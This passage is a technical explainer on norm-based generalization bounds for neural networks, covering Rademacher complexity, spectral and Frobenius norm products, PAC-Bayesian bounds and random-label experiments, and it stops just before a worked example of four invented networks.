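# Do norm-based bounds predict the generalization gap of neural networks? The empirical tests

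## What is the generalization gap, and why might weight norms bear on it?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's predictions on a set of labelled examples are as accurate as possible. Its builders want it to do well on new examples too, but it usually does somewhat worse on them. This difference is called the generalization gap. Statisticians and computer scientists have spent decades proving limits on how large the gap can be. One family of limits, the norm-based generalization bounds, depends on the size of the weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether these bounds match the behaviour of real networks.

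### Loss, error and the gap

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, larger when the prediction is worse. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for the right class and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is the classification error, the share of examples that the network gets wrong. Training mostly uses a smoother loss such as the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy therefore depends on how confidently the network makes a mistake.

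The training loss is the average loss over the N training examples. The test loss is the expected loss on a new example from the same source, which experimenters estimate by averaging over examples they kept out of training. The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss of one trained network, or the test error minus the training error when measuring error instead of loss. These definitions assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call that assumption substantial but say the dispute over neural networks does not depend on it.

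Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It misclassifies 20 of its 1,000 training photographs and 60 of 500 new ones. The training error is 2%, the test error is 12%, and the gap is 10 percentage points. If the average cross-entropy is 0.08 on the training photographs and 0.35 on the new ones, the gap in loss is 0.27. One gap can change without the other. If the network becomes more confident in its 60 mistakes, the test loss rises while the test error stays at 12%. A poor classifier can also have a small gap. Guessing by coin flip gives an error of about 50% on both sets, so the gap is about zero.

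### Layers, norms and margins

Most of the proofs concern layered ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input, a vector, by a matrix of weights and then replaces every negative entry of the result with zero; that second operation is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, written σ below. The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the highest score gives the prediction. With L layers the whole function is

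$$f(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots \sigma(W_1 x)))$$

A norm measures the size of a matrix with a single number. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, or about 7.07. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The matrix sends (1, 1), of length √2, to (3, 9), of length √90, which is a stretch of √45, or about 6.71. No vector is stretched more. The perpendicular vector (1, −1) becomes (3, −1), a stretch of √5. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of these two stretches, 45 + 5 = 50, while the spectral norm is the larger stretch alone.

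The weight-norm product, ρ, is the product of the norms of all the layers. When these are spectral norms, ρ is an upper bound on the factor by which the network can increase the distance between two inputs, because the ReLU never moves two vectors further apart. ρ can grow exponentially with depth, and fifty layers with a spectral norm of 1.1 each give a ρ of about 117. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, attribute the looseness of norm-based bounds to this growth.

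Doubling every weight in an L-layer ReLU network multiplies the product ρ by 2 to the power L. It multiplies every score by the same factor, so no prediction changes. A measure of classification error has to allow for this rescaling, which can be done using margins. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For example, if the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 2. Dividing the margin by ρ gives a normalized margin, which stays the same when the weights are doubled. Proofs usually bring in margins through the ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin is negative, 0 when it exceeds a chosen threshold γ, and decreases linearly in between. The ramp loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so an upper bound on the ramp loss is also an upper bound on the error.

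### Guarantees for a whole class of functions

For a single function chosen before anyone looks at the data, the gap poses no difficulty. Its training loss is an average of N independent numbers, and such averages stray from their expected value by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N. A trained network is different, because training picked it out precisely for doing well on those N examples. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every function in a class H at once and therefore also whichever one training picks:

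$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{training loss}(h) - \text{test loss}(h)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } h \in H\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample, and ε depends on how rich the class is. For a finite class and losses between 0 and 1, ε can be √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2N), where |H| is the number of functions. *Generalization*, a chapter in the 2024 notes for a university course on neural network theory, gives the example of choosing the best fit from 100 random, untrained networks. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε is 0.064, so the chosen network's test error is within about 6.4 percentage points of its training error.

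The same formula gives no useful bound for a network of ordinary size. If each of a network's 1,649,402 weights is stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32 × 1,649,402) such networks. With 50,000 training images, ε is then about 19. Since an error can never exceed 1, a bound on the error of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing.

Counting functions is crude in any case, and impossible for infinite classes. Rademacher complexity replaces the count with a measure of how well the class can fit noise:

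$$R = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sup_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

R measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Each training input gets a sign sᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and R is the agreement between the signs and the best-matching function in the class, averaged over all possible tosses. R is 0 for a class with one function and 1 for a class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce every pattern of signs. For two-class problems and a function that fits all N training examples, Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, state that the test error is at most 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2N), with probability at least 1 − δ. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.018, so the bound depends almost entirely on R. If R is one half or more, the bound is vacuous because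 the test error can never exceed 1.

### Why counting weights failed

The older way to measure the richness of a network class was its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the 1990s, Bartlett noted in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* that the known bounds on this dimension for neural networks grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. A useful guarantee would then need more examples than weights, but Bartlett also noted that networks often did well with far fewer.

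Later experiments sharpened the conflict. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to reach zero training error. Test error kept falling as the network grew beyond that size, although the surplus capacity should have raised it. This happened even when the researchers randomly changed 5% of the labels in a smaller training set, adding noise that the larger networks had the capacity to fit.

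*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the training method limits networks to a small and simple part of what the architecture can express, which would keep them from fitting noise. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights step by step on small batches of examples. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training. The researchers replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. They did no better than guessing on the test images, since the random labels had no relation to what the images showed.

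| Network | Weights | Gap in error, true labels (points) | Gap in error, random labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 14.3 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 23.9 | 90.0 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6 | 89.5 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5 | 88.7 |

These gaps follow from the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report for training without data augmentation or any penalty on the weights. Within each row, only the labels differ. A bound computed only from the architecture, the number of examples and the training procedure must therefore take the same value in both columns. Because it has to hold for the random labels, that value must be about 0.9 or more, which makes the bound useless for the true labels. In the formula above, R is close to 1 and the limit on the error is close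 to 2. The true-label gaps are also hard to explain by counting weights, because Inception and the three-layer network have nearly the same number of weights, yet one gap is more than three times the other.

The result also held for larger images. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2N + d weights can produce any labels on N distinct inputs of dimension d. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

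*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, argues that the random-label experiments also undermine explanations based on weight norms, because networks can still memorize random labels under weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. That conclusion seems premature. The experiments show that the usual penalty does not keep weights small enough to prevent memorization, but not that networks trained on true and random labels end up with equal norms. The same settings might produce small weights on true labels and large ones on random labels, in which case a bound computed from the final weights would differ between the two.

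### Small weights in a large network

Bartlett proposed that the size of the weights matters more than their number. His networks used sigmoid units, which pass each sum through a smooth S-shaped curve. Small weights keep the sums in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight, so the network behaves much like a linear function however many units it has. ReLU networks have no such region. Shrinking their weights only shrinks their scores, so the size of their weights has to be judged relative to the margins.

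Linear predictors are the simplest case in which a bound on the generalization gap depends on the size of the weights and not on their number. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, start from the well-known fact that if the weight vector has length at most A and the inputs have length at most B, the gap with N training examples is at most of order AB/√N for losses that change no faster than the prediction does. They then extend the example to a deep network with one ReLU unit per layer. However many layers it has, this network can compute only what a single unit could, and its bound depends on the product of the layers' norms and not on the depth. That product is therefore the natural quantity to try for general networks, where each layer has a weight matrix instead of a single number.

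The idea would also explain why adding units to a network need not worsen its generalization. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that training tends to find low-norm solutions even without explicit regularization, and that extra units may allow a fit with a smaller overall norm. A wider network could then be simpler, as measured by its norm. They offered this as a conjecture, partly by analogy with matrix factorization, where limiting the norm of the factors often works better than limiting their number of columns.

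Small weights in one network do not guarantee a small gap. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the theorems concern classes of functions, and they know of none linking the simplicity of an individual model to its gap. Norm-based bounds therefore apply simultaneously to every network whose norm product stays below a given level. That restricted class may have an R far below 1 even though the unrestricted class can fit anything. For the restriction to help, most networks that memorize random labels must fall outside the class. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) therefore required any proposed complexity measure to be much lower for networks trained on real labels than for those trained on random ones.

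An early experiment showed that the predictor with the smaller norm need not be the better one. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method that picks the solution of smallest norm. The norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the test error halved. This is not a clean test of a bound, because preprocessing changes the inputs and the guarantee for linear methods also depends on the inputs' length.

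For layered networks, the bounds that came out of this programme have roughly the form

$$\text{test loss} - \text{training loss} \;\le\; c_1\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{N}} \;+\; c_2\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{N}}$$

with high probability, for every network whose weight-norm product is at most ρ. M is the loss ceiling, the largest loss any possible example could incur, fixed before anyone sees the data (for the ramp loss it is 1). The factor c₁ collects such things as the length of the inputs, the depth and, for the ramp loss, 1/γ; c₂ depends on the confidence required. Inequalities of this kind are theorems and no experiment will overturn them. But they are only upper limits, and Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, still class the norm-based ones as generally vacuous for deep networks. A limit a thousand times too high might nonetheless double whenever the gap doubles, in which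 case it would have caught something real about why networks generalize. It might equally rise while the gap falls. Does the right-hand side, then, tell us how the gap of real networks behaves?

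## How do the weight-norm product and the loss-over-root-N term arise?

In that inequality, the M/√N term accounts for chance in drawing the training set, and the ρ/√N term accounts for selecting one function from many during training. The proof uses the network's structure only in its second half.

### Luck and choice: the general theorem

Sutherland (2024), in *Rademacher Complexity*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the first half in full, for any class H and any loss between 0 and M. Its object is the worst gap in the class,

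$$G(S)=\sup_{h\in H}\big[\text{test loss}(h)-\text{training loss}_S(h)\big]$$

where S is the training set.

Replacing one of the N training examples with any other possible example changes the training loss of every network in H by at most M/N, so G also changes by at most M/N. McDiarmid's inequality applies to functions of N independent random inputs. If changing any single input changes the function by at most c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the function exceeds its average by at most c√(N ln(1/δ)/2). With c = M/N this becomes M√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), the second term of the bound. M must be an upper bound on the loss over all possible examples, because the replacement could be any of them.

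What remains is the average of G over training sets. The proof introduces a second, imaginary sample S′ of N fresh examples, the "ghost sample", whose average loss has the test loss as its expected value. The average of G is then no larger than the average of the biggest difference, over all of H, between the loss on S′ and the loss on S. (The step can only increase the value, because the maximizing network may now suit the particular S′ as well.)

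Now pair the first example of S with the first of S′, and so on. Both came from the same source, so exchanging them changes nothing on average, and a coin toss can decide for each pair whether to exchange. Every exchange flips the sign of one term in the difference, which turns the difference into a sum with random signs. Its S′ part and its S part each contribute one copy of the Rademacher complexity of the losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H therefore satisfies

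$$\text{test loss}(h)-\text{training loss}(h)\;\le\;2R(\ell\circ H)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here ℓ∘H is the class of losses that the networks in H produce, and R is an average over training sets. With M = 1, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.0055. The value quoted earlier for the same numbers, 0.018, is larger because it comes from a version that computes R on the actual training set, as *Generalization* does. Replacing the average R with the observed one requires applying McDiarmid's inequality again. Since the bound contains 2R, this adds two deviations to the original one, making three in total.

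### From the losses to the network's scores

The slope of the loss connects the complexity of the losses, which the theorem uses, to the complexity of the scores, which the weights determine. A function is κ-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than κ times the change in its input. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, is 1-Lipschitz. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 over an interval of length γ, so it is 1/γ-Lipschitz.

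Talagrand's contraction lemma states that passing every prediction through a κ-Lipschitz function multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most κ. The proof handles one training example at a time. If its coin comes up heads, the best-matching function in the class makes the transformed prediction large, and if tails, another function makes it small. The average over both outcomes involves only the difference between the two transformed predictions, and for κ = 1 that difference is no larger than the difference between the predictions themselves. For two classes and the ramp loss, then,

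$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training ramp loss}+\frac{2}{\gamma}R(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The margin γ therefore appears in the denominator of the complexity term. A larger γ shrinks this term but raises the training ramp loss, because more examples then have margins below γ.

### Peeling off the layers

For a linear predictor whose weight vector w has length at most A and whose inputs have length at most B, R(H) is at most AB/√N. The agreement between the predictions and the random signs is the dot product of w with Σsᵢxᵢ, divided by N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best w points along that vector and achieves A‖Σsᵢxᵢ‖/N. The sum Σsᵢxᵢ is a random walk of N steps, each of length at most B. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms in its squared length cancel on average, so its expected length is at most B√N. Multiplying by A/N gives AB/√N. The √N appears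 in all these bounds because a random walk of N steps gets only about √N steps away from its start.

A deep network needs the same calculation with ReLU layers between the weights and the inputs. Suppose layer j has a Frobenius norm of at most aⱼ. The last layer is a single row of weights, so Cauchy–Schwarz takes out a factor a_L as before and leaves the length of a signed sum of the previous layer's outputs. One inequality then removes each hidden layer in turn:

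$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{g,\,W}\Big\|\sum_i s_i\,\sigma(W g(x_i))\Big\|\;\le\;2a\;\mathbb{E}\sup_{g}\Big\|\sum_i s_i\,g(x_i)\Big\|$$

Here g is the function that the earlier layers compute, and W ranges over matrices with Frobenius norm at most a. The argument has four steps.

1. The squared length on the left is a sum over the units of the layer. Multiplying a unit's weights by a positive number multiplies its ReLU output by the same number, so each unit contributes its squared row length times the contribution of a row of length 1.
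2. The squared row lengths add up to at most a². The total is therefore largest when a single unit has all the weight. This is why the width of the layer drops out.
3. What is left is the absolute value of one signed sum. The sum and its negative are equally likely, because all the coins could have landed the other way, so removing the absolute value costs at most a factor of 2.
4. The contraction lemma removes the ReLU, whose slope never exceeds 1, and Cauchy–Schwarz removes the row of length 1.

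After L − 1 hidden layers only the random walk of the inputs remains, and

$$R(H)\;\le\;2^{L-1}\,\frac{B\,a_1a_2\cdots a_L}{\sqrt N}$$

The norms multiply because each layer can amplify what the layer below has already amplified. Galanti and colleagues extended the same method to convolutional networks.

### Three forms of the bound

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved essentially this inequality for a whole family of norms. Their bound does not depend on the network's width when the norm is the Frobenius norm or the limit is on the sum of absolute weights entering each unit, but it does when the limit is on the Euclidean length of those weights. Under that last limit, a wide enough network with at least three layers can fit any labelling of any number of points with an arbitrarily small norm product, so a small product does not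 guarantee a small generalization gap.

The same paper connects the product with weight decay. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the function unchanged. The smallest sum of squared Frobenius norms that such rebalancing can reach is L·ρ^(2/L), where ρ is the smallest product that can express the function. Limiting the ordinary weight-decay penalty is therefore equivalent to limiting the product, and Neyshabur and colleagues prove that under such a limit the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with depth.

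The factor 2^(L−1) is another matter. Even when every layer has a norm of 1, it doubles the bound with each added layer. According to Golowich and colleagues, the 2 in each peeling step is generally unavoidable, but its accumulation is not. They rewrite the complexity before peeling:

$$N\cdot R(H)\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\ln\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i s_i h(x_i)\Big)$$

for any positive λ, and then peel inside the exponential. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but now inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L ln 2. The best choice of λ reduces this further to a square root:

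$$R(H)\;\le\;\big(\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot L}+1\big)\frac{B\,\rho}{\sqrt N}$$

where ρ is the product of the Frobenius norms. For five layers the factor in front falls from 16 to about 3.6. For fifty it falls from more than 500 trillion to 9.3.

Golowich and colleagues also give a bound with no explicit dependence on depth. If a network computes something non-trivial and its Frobenius product is moderate, at least one layer must be close to a rank-1 matrix, whose output depends on a single number. Replacing that layer with its rank-1 approximation barely changes the function and in effect makes the network shallower. The resulting bound shrinks more slowly with N, roughly as N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/2). They call the assumption of a bounded product quite restrictive in practice, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in each of L layers already makes the product 2^L.

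Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replaced peeling by approximation. For each layer they construct a finite list of matrices such that every permitted matrix has a close stand-in on the list. An error made in one layer then passes through the later ones, and each can magnify it by at most its spectral norm. The product of spectral norms thus measures how accurate the stand-ins have to be. Combining the lists gives a finite class of networks, and the logarithm of its size plays much the same role as ln|H| in the simple bound for finite classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every network and every margin γ,

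$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training ramp loss}+\tilde O\Big(\frac{B\,C}{\gamma\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\Big)$$

$$C=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_{\sigma}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_i\|_{\text{rows}}}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, ‖W‖_σ is the spectral norm, and ‖W‖_rows is the sum of the lengths of the rows. The second bracket is a correction factor of at least L^(3/2), since each ratio in it is at least 1. It grows when a matrix spreads its weight over many rows. The original theorem also allows subtracting a fixed reference matrix from each layer before measuring the rows, such as the identity for a residual network, whose layers each add a correction to their input. The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of classes k, whereas earlier analyses treated each score separately, which added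 a factor of √k.

Two artificial networks show how far the forms can differ. Both have five layers, each with a 100 × 100 weight matrix. Every matrix in the first network is the identity, while every matrix in the second has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The spectral product is 1 for both, but the identity has a Frobenius norm of 10, so the first network's Frobenius product is 100,000. The table gives the number that multiplies B/√N.

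| Bound | Norm in the product | Identity layers | Layers with a single 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2015 | Frobenius | 1,600,000 | 16 |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius | 363,000 | 3.6 |
| Bartlett and colleagues (constants and logarithms omitted) | spectral, with correction factor | 1,118 | 11 |

The spectral form is far smaller when a layer acts strongly in many directions, and somewhat larger when it acts in only one direction. With 50,000 examples, √N is about 224, so if B/γ is 1, even the smallest entry for the identity network gives a value of about 5.

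All three bounds need a product of norms. Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that contains the product of Frobenius norms divided by √N. They also show that spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of the network's width, so such a bound also needs some correction factor.

### What a doubling costs

If the norm of every layer in a five-layer network doubles while the margins stay the same, the product of the norms grows by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. The depth factors and the ratios in the correction factor do not change, so the complexity term of all three bounds also grows 32-fold. Only a larger N can offset this, and because the term is divided by √N, it would take 32² = 1,024 times as much data. A network with 50,000 training examples would need 51.2 million. A ten-layer network would need over a million times as much data.

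*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, by Neyshabur and colleagues, examines a measure that expresses the same fact in terms of capacity, which is proportional to the number of examples required. The measure is the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, with a factor of 4 per layer, divided by the squared margin. If the norm of each of five layers grows by 10%, the number of examples required rises by a factor of 2.6.

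The condition on the margins is essential because doubling all the weights of a trained network leaves its normalized margins unchanged. In the example, the two networks have the same unnormalized margins, but one has layer weights twice as large.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, weaken the dependence on the product by exploiting the rank of the weight matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in its output, and in deep trained networks it is often approximately low. Bounds based on the product of Frobenius norms benefit little from low rank. If each of the L layers has a spectral norm of 1 and stretches r directions equally, such a bound still requires about r^L examples.

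The proof splits each matrix in two by its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The part with large singular values has low rank, so few numbers describe it and the proof can handle it by counting parameters. The part with small singular values has a small norm, so the proof uses a norm-based argument there. An index p between 0 and 2 controls where the split falls. In the resulting bound, the number of examples required grows with the spectral product raised to the power 2p/(p + 2), compared with a power of 2 in the older bounds.

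At p = 0 the product disappears, apart from logarithms of the individual norms, and the number of examples required is of order width × rank × depth². For a width of 1,000, a rank of 10 and five layers, that is 250,000 examples, against 25 million for a plain parameter count, ignoring constants and logarithms in both. With logarithms still ignored, doubling every norm in the five-layer example requires no extra data at p = 0, about 10 times the data at p = 1 and 32 times at p = 2. The bound holds for all values of p simultaneously, so one can choose the best value for each layer after training. Larger values of p help when the small singular values are not quite zero, but they reintroduce the norm product.

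Ledent and colleagues' second theorem replaces part of the product with a measurement. Multiplying the spectral norms of the first few layers gives the largest possible signal at that depth, but real inputs usually produce much weaker signals. For the earlier layers, the theorem therefore uses the largest signal observed on the training inputs, and it keeps spectral norms for the later ones.

PAC-Bayesian bounds reach the norm product by a different route. They apply to a network with random noise added to its weights. The complexity term is the divergence between two distributions: the noisy weights after training, and a "prior" that does not depend on the data. If the noise has variance v in every weight and the prior has the same variance around zero, the divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2v. More noise therefore means a smaller bound, but the noise may not spoil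 the predictions, and the proof requires it to shift the scores by less than γ/4 at least half the time. A disturbance in one layer passes through all the others, so a large spectral product permits only a little noise. For a network of width h this gives a required number of examples of order

$$\frac{B^2L^2\,h\ln(Lh)}{\gamma^2}\prod_{l}\|W_l\|_\sigma^2\sum_{l}\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_\sigma^2}$$

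where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, observe that equal noise in all weights is wasteful, since some directions in weight space hardly affect the output. They describe the effect of the noise by a "sensitivity matrix", find the noise distribution that minimizes an upper limit on the divergence, and obtain a different bound for each structure that the matrix may have. If only as many directions matter as there are classes, the number of classes replaces h ln(Lh). For five layers of width 1,000 and ten classes, 10 takes the place of roughly 8,500, which makes the bound on the gap about 29 times smaller. With no such structure their framework gives h², which is worse than the older result.

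For fully connected networks, the squared spectral product remains throughout, so doubling all five norms still requires 1,024 times as much data to get the same bound. Yi and colleagues improve the factor multiplying this product. Of the two refinements, only the rank-based one changes how the bound depends on the norms.

### Norms that nobody knew in advance

The peeling argument requires norm limits a₁, …, a_L that are fixed before anyone sees the data. The actual norms are known only after training and depend on the sample. Using them as the limits would make the function class depend on the data, which would invalidate the proof.

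The remedy is to prove a separate bound for each of a series of limits on the product, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and to allow the j-th bound to fail with probability δ/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, one applies the bound for the smallest limit that is at least as large as the network's product. For ReLU networks and the Frobenius form of the bound, a series of limits on the product is enough, since rescaling the layers against each other can balance their individual norms.

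This loosens the bound only a little. If the product is above 1, the limit is at most twice the product, and a finer series would bring it closer. The confidence term grows because ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1/δ) + ln(j(j + 1)). For a product of one million, j is 20 and ln(j(j + 1)) is about 6. With 50,000 examples, 95% confidence and M = 1, the confidence term rises from 0.0055 to 0.0095.

The same device lets the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues hold for all margins γ and all networks simultaneously. PAC-Bayesian proofs need it to set the variance of the noise, because the prior has the same variance and must not depend on the trained weights. They fix an approximate value of the typical spectral norm, prove the bound for all networks close to that value, and combine the bounds for enough values to cover every case.

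### Why the largest training loss cannot replace the loss ceiling

Many losses, such as cross-entropy, have no upper bound. Cross-entropy goes to infinity as the predicted probability of the correct class goes to zero. The largest loss among the N training examples after training is not a safe value for M, because a new example can have a larger loss.

Using the largest observed training loss in place of M goes wrong for a network that has memorized random labels. If there are ten classes and the network assigns a probability of 0.999 to the given label of every training example, its largest training loss is 0.001. New examples also have random labels, so the network misclassifies 90% of them, and its test cross-entropy is at least ln 10, or about 2.3, whatever probabilities it outputs. If it is equally confident on new examples and divides the remaining 0.001 evenly among the other nine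 classes, the test loss is about 8.2. Yet with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the loss-over-root-N term would be only about 0.000005. This state is easy to reach in practice. The networks of Zhang and colleagues came close to it, and an AlexNet that Bartlett and colleagues trained on random CIFAR-10 labels had no training errors and a gap of 0.9 between test and training error.

A class with a single function shows that the altered inequality can fail. Its Rademacher complexity is zero, so the first term can't keep the inequality true, as it might for a class able to memorize random labels. Suppose the function's loss is one million on one example in 100,000 and 0 on the rest, so that its test loss is 10. A training set of 1,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing none of the bad ones, in which case the largest training loss is 0. If M is set to 0, the inequality limits the gap to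 at most 0, although the gap is 10. Setting M to the true maximum of one million gives a limit of about 38,700 at 95% confidence, which is correct but very loose.

There are three legitimate ways to obtain a ceiling M on the loss. The first is to use the ramp loss, which has M = 1 by construction. The second, which Ledent and colleagues use for regression, is to cut off the squared error at a fixed value. The third is to derive the ceiling from the norms. Since a ReLU never lengthens a vector, the network's score cannot exceed ρB in absolute value, where ρ may be the spectral product or the larger Frobenius product. The theorem only requires the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss, and for the logistic loss this difference is exactly ρB when the scores run from −ρB to ρB. Sutherland uses the linear version of this argument, with the length of the weight vector in place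 of ρ.

A norm limit thus turns the second term of the bound into another multiple of ρ/√N. With the constants of Golowich and colleagues, five layers, the logistic loss and 95% confidence, the gap is at most

$$\frac{\rho B}{\sqrt N}\,(7.3+1.2)$$

where 7.3 comes from the complexity and 1.2 from the ceiling. Anyone who computes M in this way has a bound with one variable part, since M rises and falls with the norm product. (A product measured after training again requires the series of limits from above, which adds slightly to both numbers.)

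### How the training loss can enter a bound

A small training loss can give a smaller bound, but the loss has to enter as an average, and this requires a different proof. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, start from the slope of the loss. The contraction lemma uses the steepest slope anywhere. But if a loss is never negative and its slope changes at a rate of at most β, the slope at any point is at most √(4β × the loss at that point). For example, half the squared error, for which β = 1, has a slope of 0.2 in size where the loss is 0.02. Near a good fit the loss is almost flat, so small differences between functions hardly affect it.

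The proof therefore looks only at the functions in the class whose average training loss is at most some value r, and shows that the complexity of their losses shrinks in proportion to √r. Write T for the average training loss of the network h, and R for the complexity of the class, taken for the worst possible set of N inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of every h in the class is at most

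$$K\Big[\sqrt{T}\Big(\sqrt{\beta}\,\ln^{1.5}\!N\;R+\sqrt{\tfrac{M\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\Big)+\beta\ln^{3}\!N\;R^2+\tfrac{M\ln(1/\delta)}{N}\Big]$$

where K is a constant. When T is zero, everything that falls only like 1/√N vanishes. Since R is proportional to ρ/√N, the remaining complexity term is proportional to ρ²/N, apart from logarithms. Such a rate is "optimistic" because it improves when the class contains a function that fits well.

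The network with memorized labels has an average training loss close to zero, but the R² term remains and is large for a class that can fit random labels, so the network is not a counterexample here. The five-layer calculation also still holds, since doubling every norm multiplies ρ² by 1,024 and compensating again takes 1,024 times as much data.

The theorem requires a smooth loss, which excludes the ramp loss because it has two corners. For losses with corners, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines, the gap may shrink only like 1/√N even when a perfect fit exists. The confidence terms still depend on the ceiling M, although Srebro and colleagues suspect that a bound on the average gap could avoid it. They show only that K is below 100,000. If K were that large, the last term alone would be about 6M with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, or six times the largest possible loss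 on one example.

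## What does a bound predict that an experiment could refute?

Since the bounds are theorems, an experiment can only contradict a stronger claim than the one in the proof. Four readings of a bound need separating, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. The gap never exceeds the bound.
2. The bound is numerically close to the gap.
3. The bound ranks networks correctly, so that of any two networks the one with the larger bound has the larger gap.
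4. The bound has the right exponents, so that the gap changes by the same factor as the bound when the norms or the number of examples change.

### Valid, close, or correctly ordered

If a measured gap exceeded the bound, the likely cause would be a broken assumption. For example, the test images might come from a different source than the training images, or someone might have used the largest training loss as the loss ceiling M. The cause could also be an unlucky training set, which has a probability of at most δ. In either case, we couldn't conclude from the result whether norms matter.

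A bound that is close to the true gap is more useful as a guarantee, but closeness alone doesn't explain why a network generalizes. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the error on held-out examples already gives a sharp estimate of the test error. That estimate is nearly worthless as a theory, because it depends on every detail of the weights and the data. Closeness may also be too strict a requirement. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) cites a result by Gastpar and colleagues that bounds cannot be uniformly tight for overparameterized networks.

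A milder version of the second reading allows the scale to be wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues predict the gap as a·C + b, where C is a generalization measure, a number computed from the trained network and its training data that is meant to rise with the gap. The same a ≥ 0 and b must be used for 1,000 different combinations of settings. A measure passes if its worst squared error is smaller than that of a constant prediction (a = 0).

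Multiplying a bound by 1,000, squaring it or taking its logarithm does not change how it ranks networks, so even a vacuous bound can pass a ranking test. A close bound can still rank networks incorrectly, because a bound that always lies between the gap and k times the gap is certain to order two networks correctly only when their gaps differ by more than a factor of k.

The following four networks are invented. Each has 10,000 training examples. The loss is the ramp loss (so M = 1), and the constants c₁ and c₂ are both 1, so the bound is (ρ + 1)/100.

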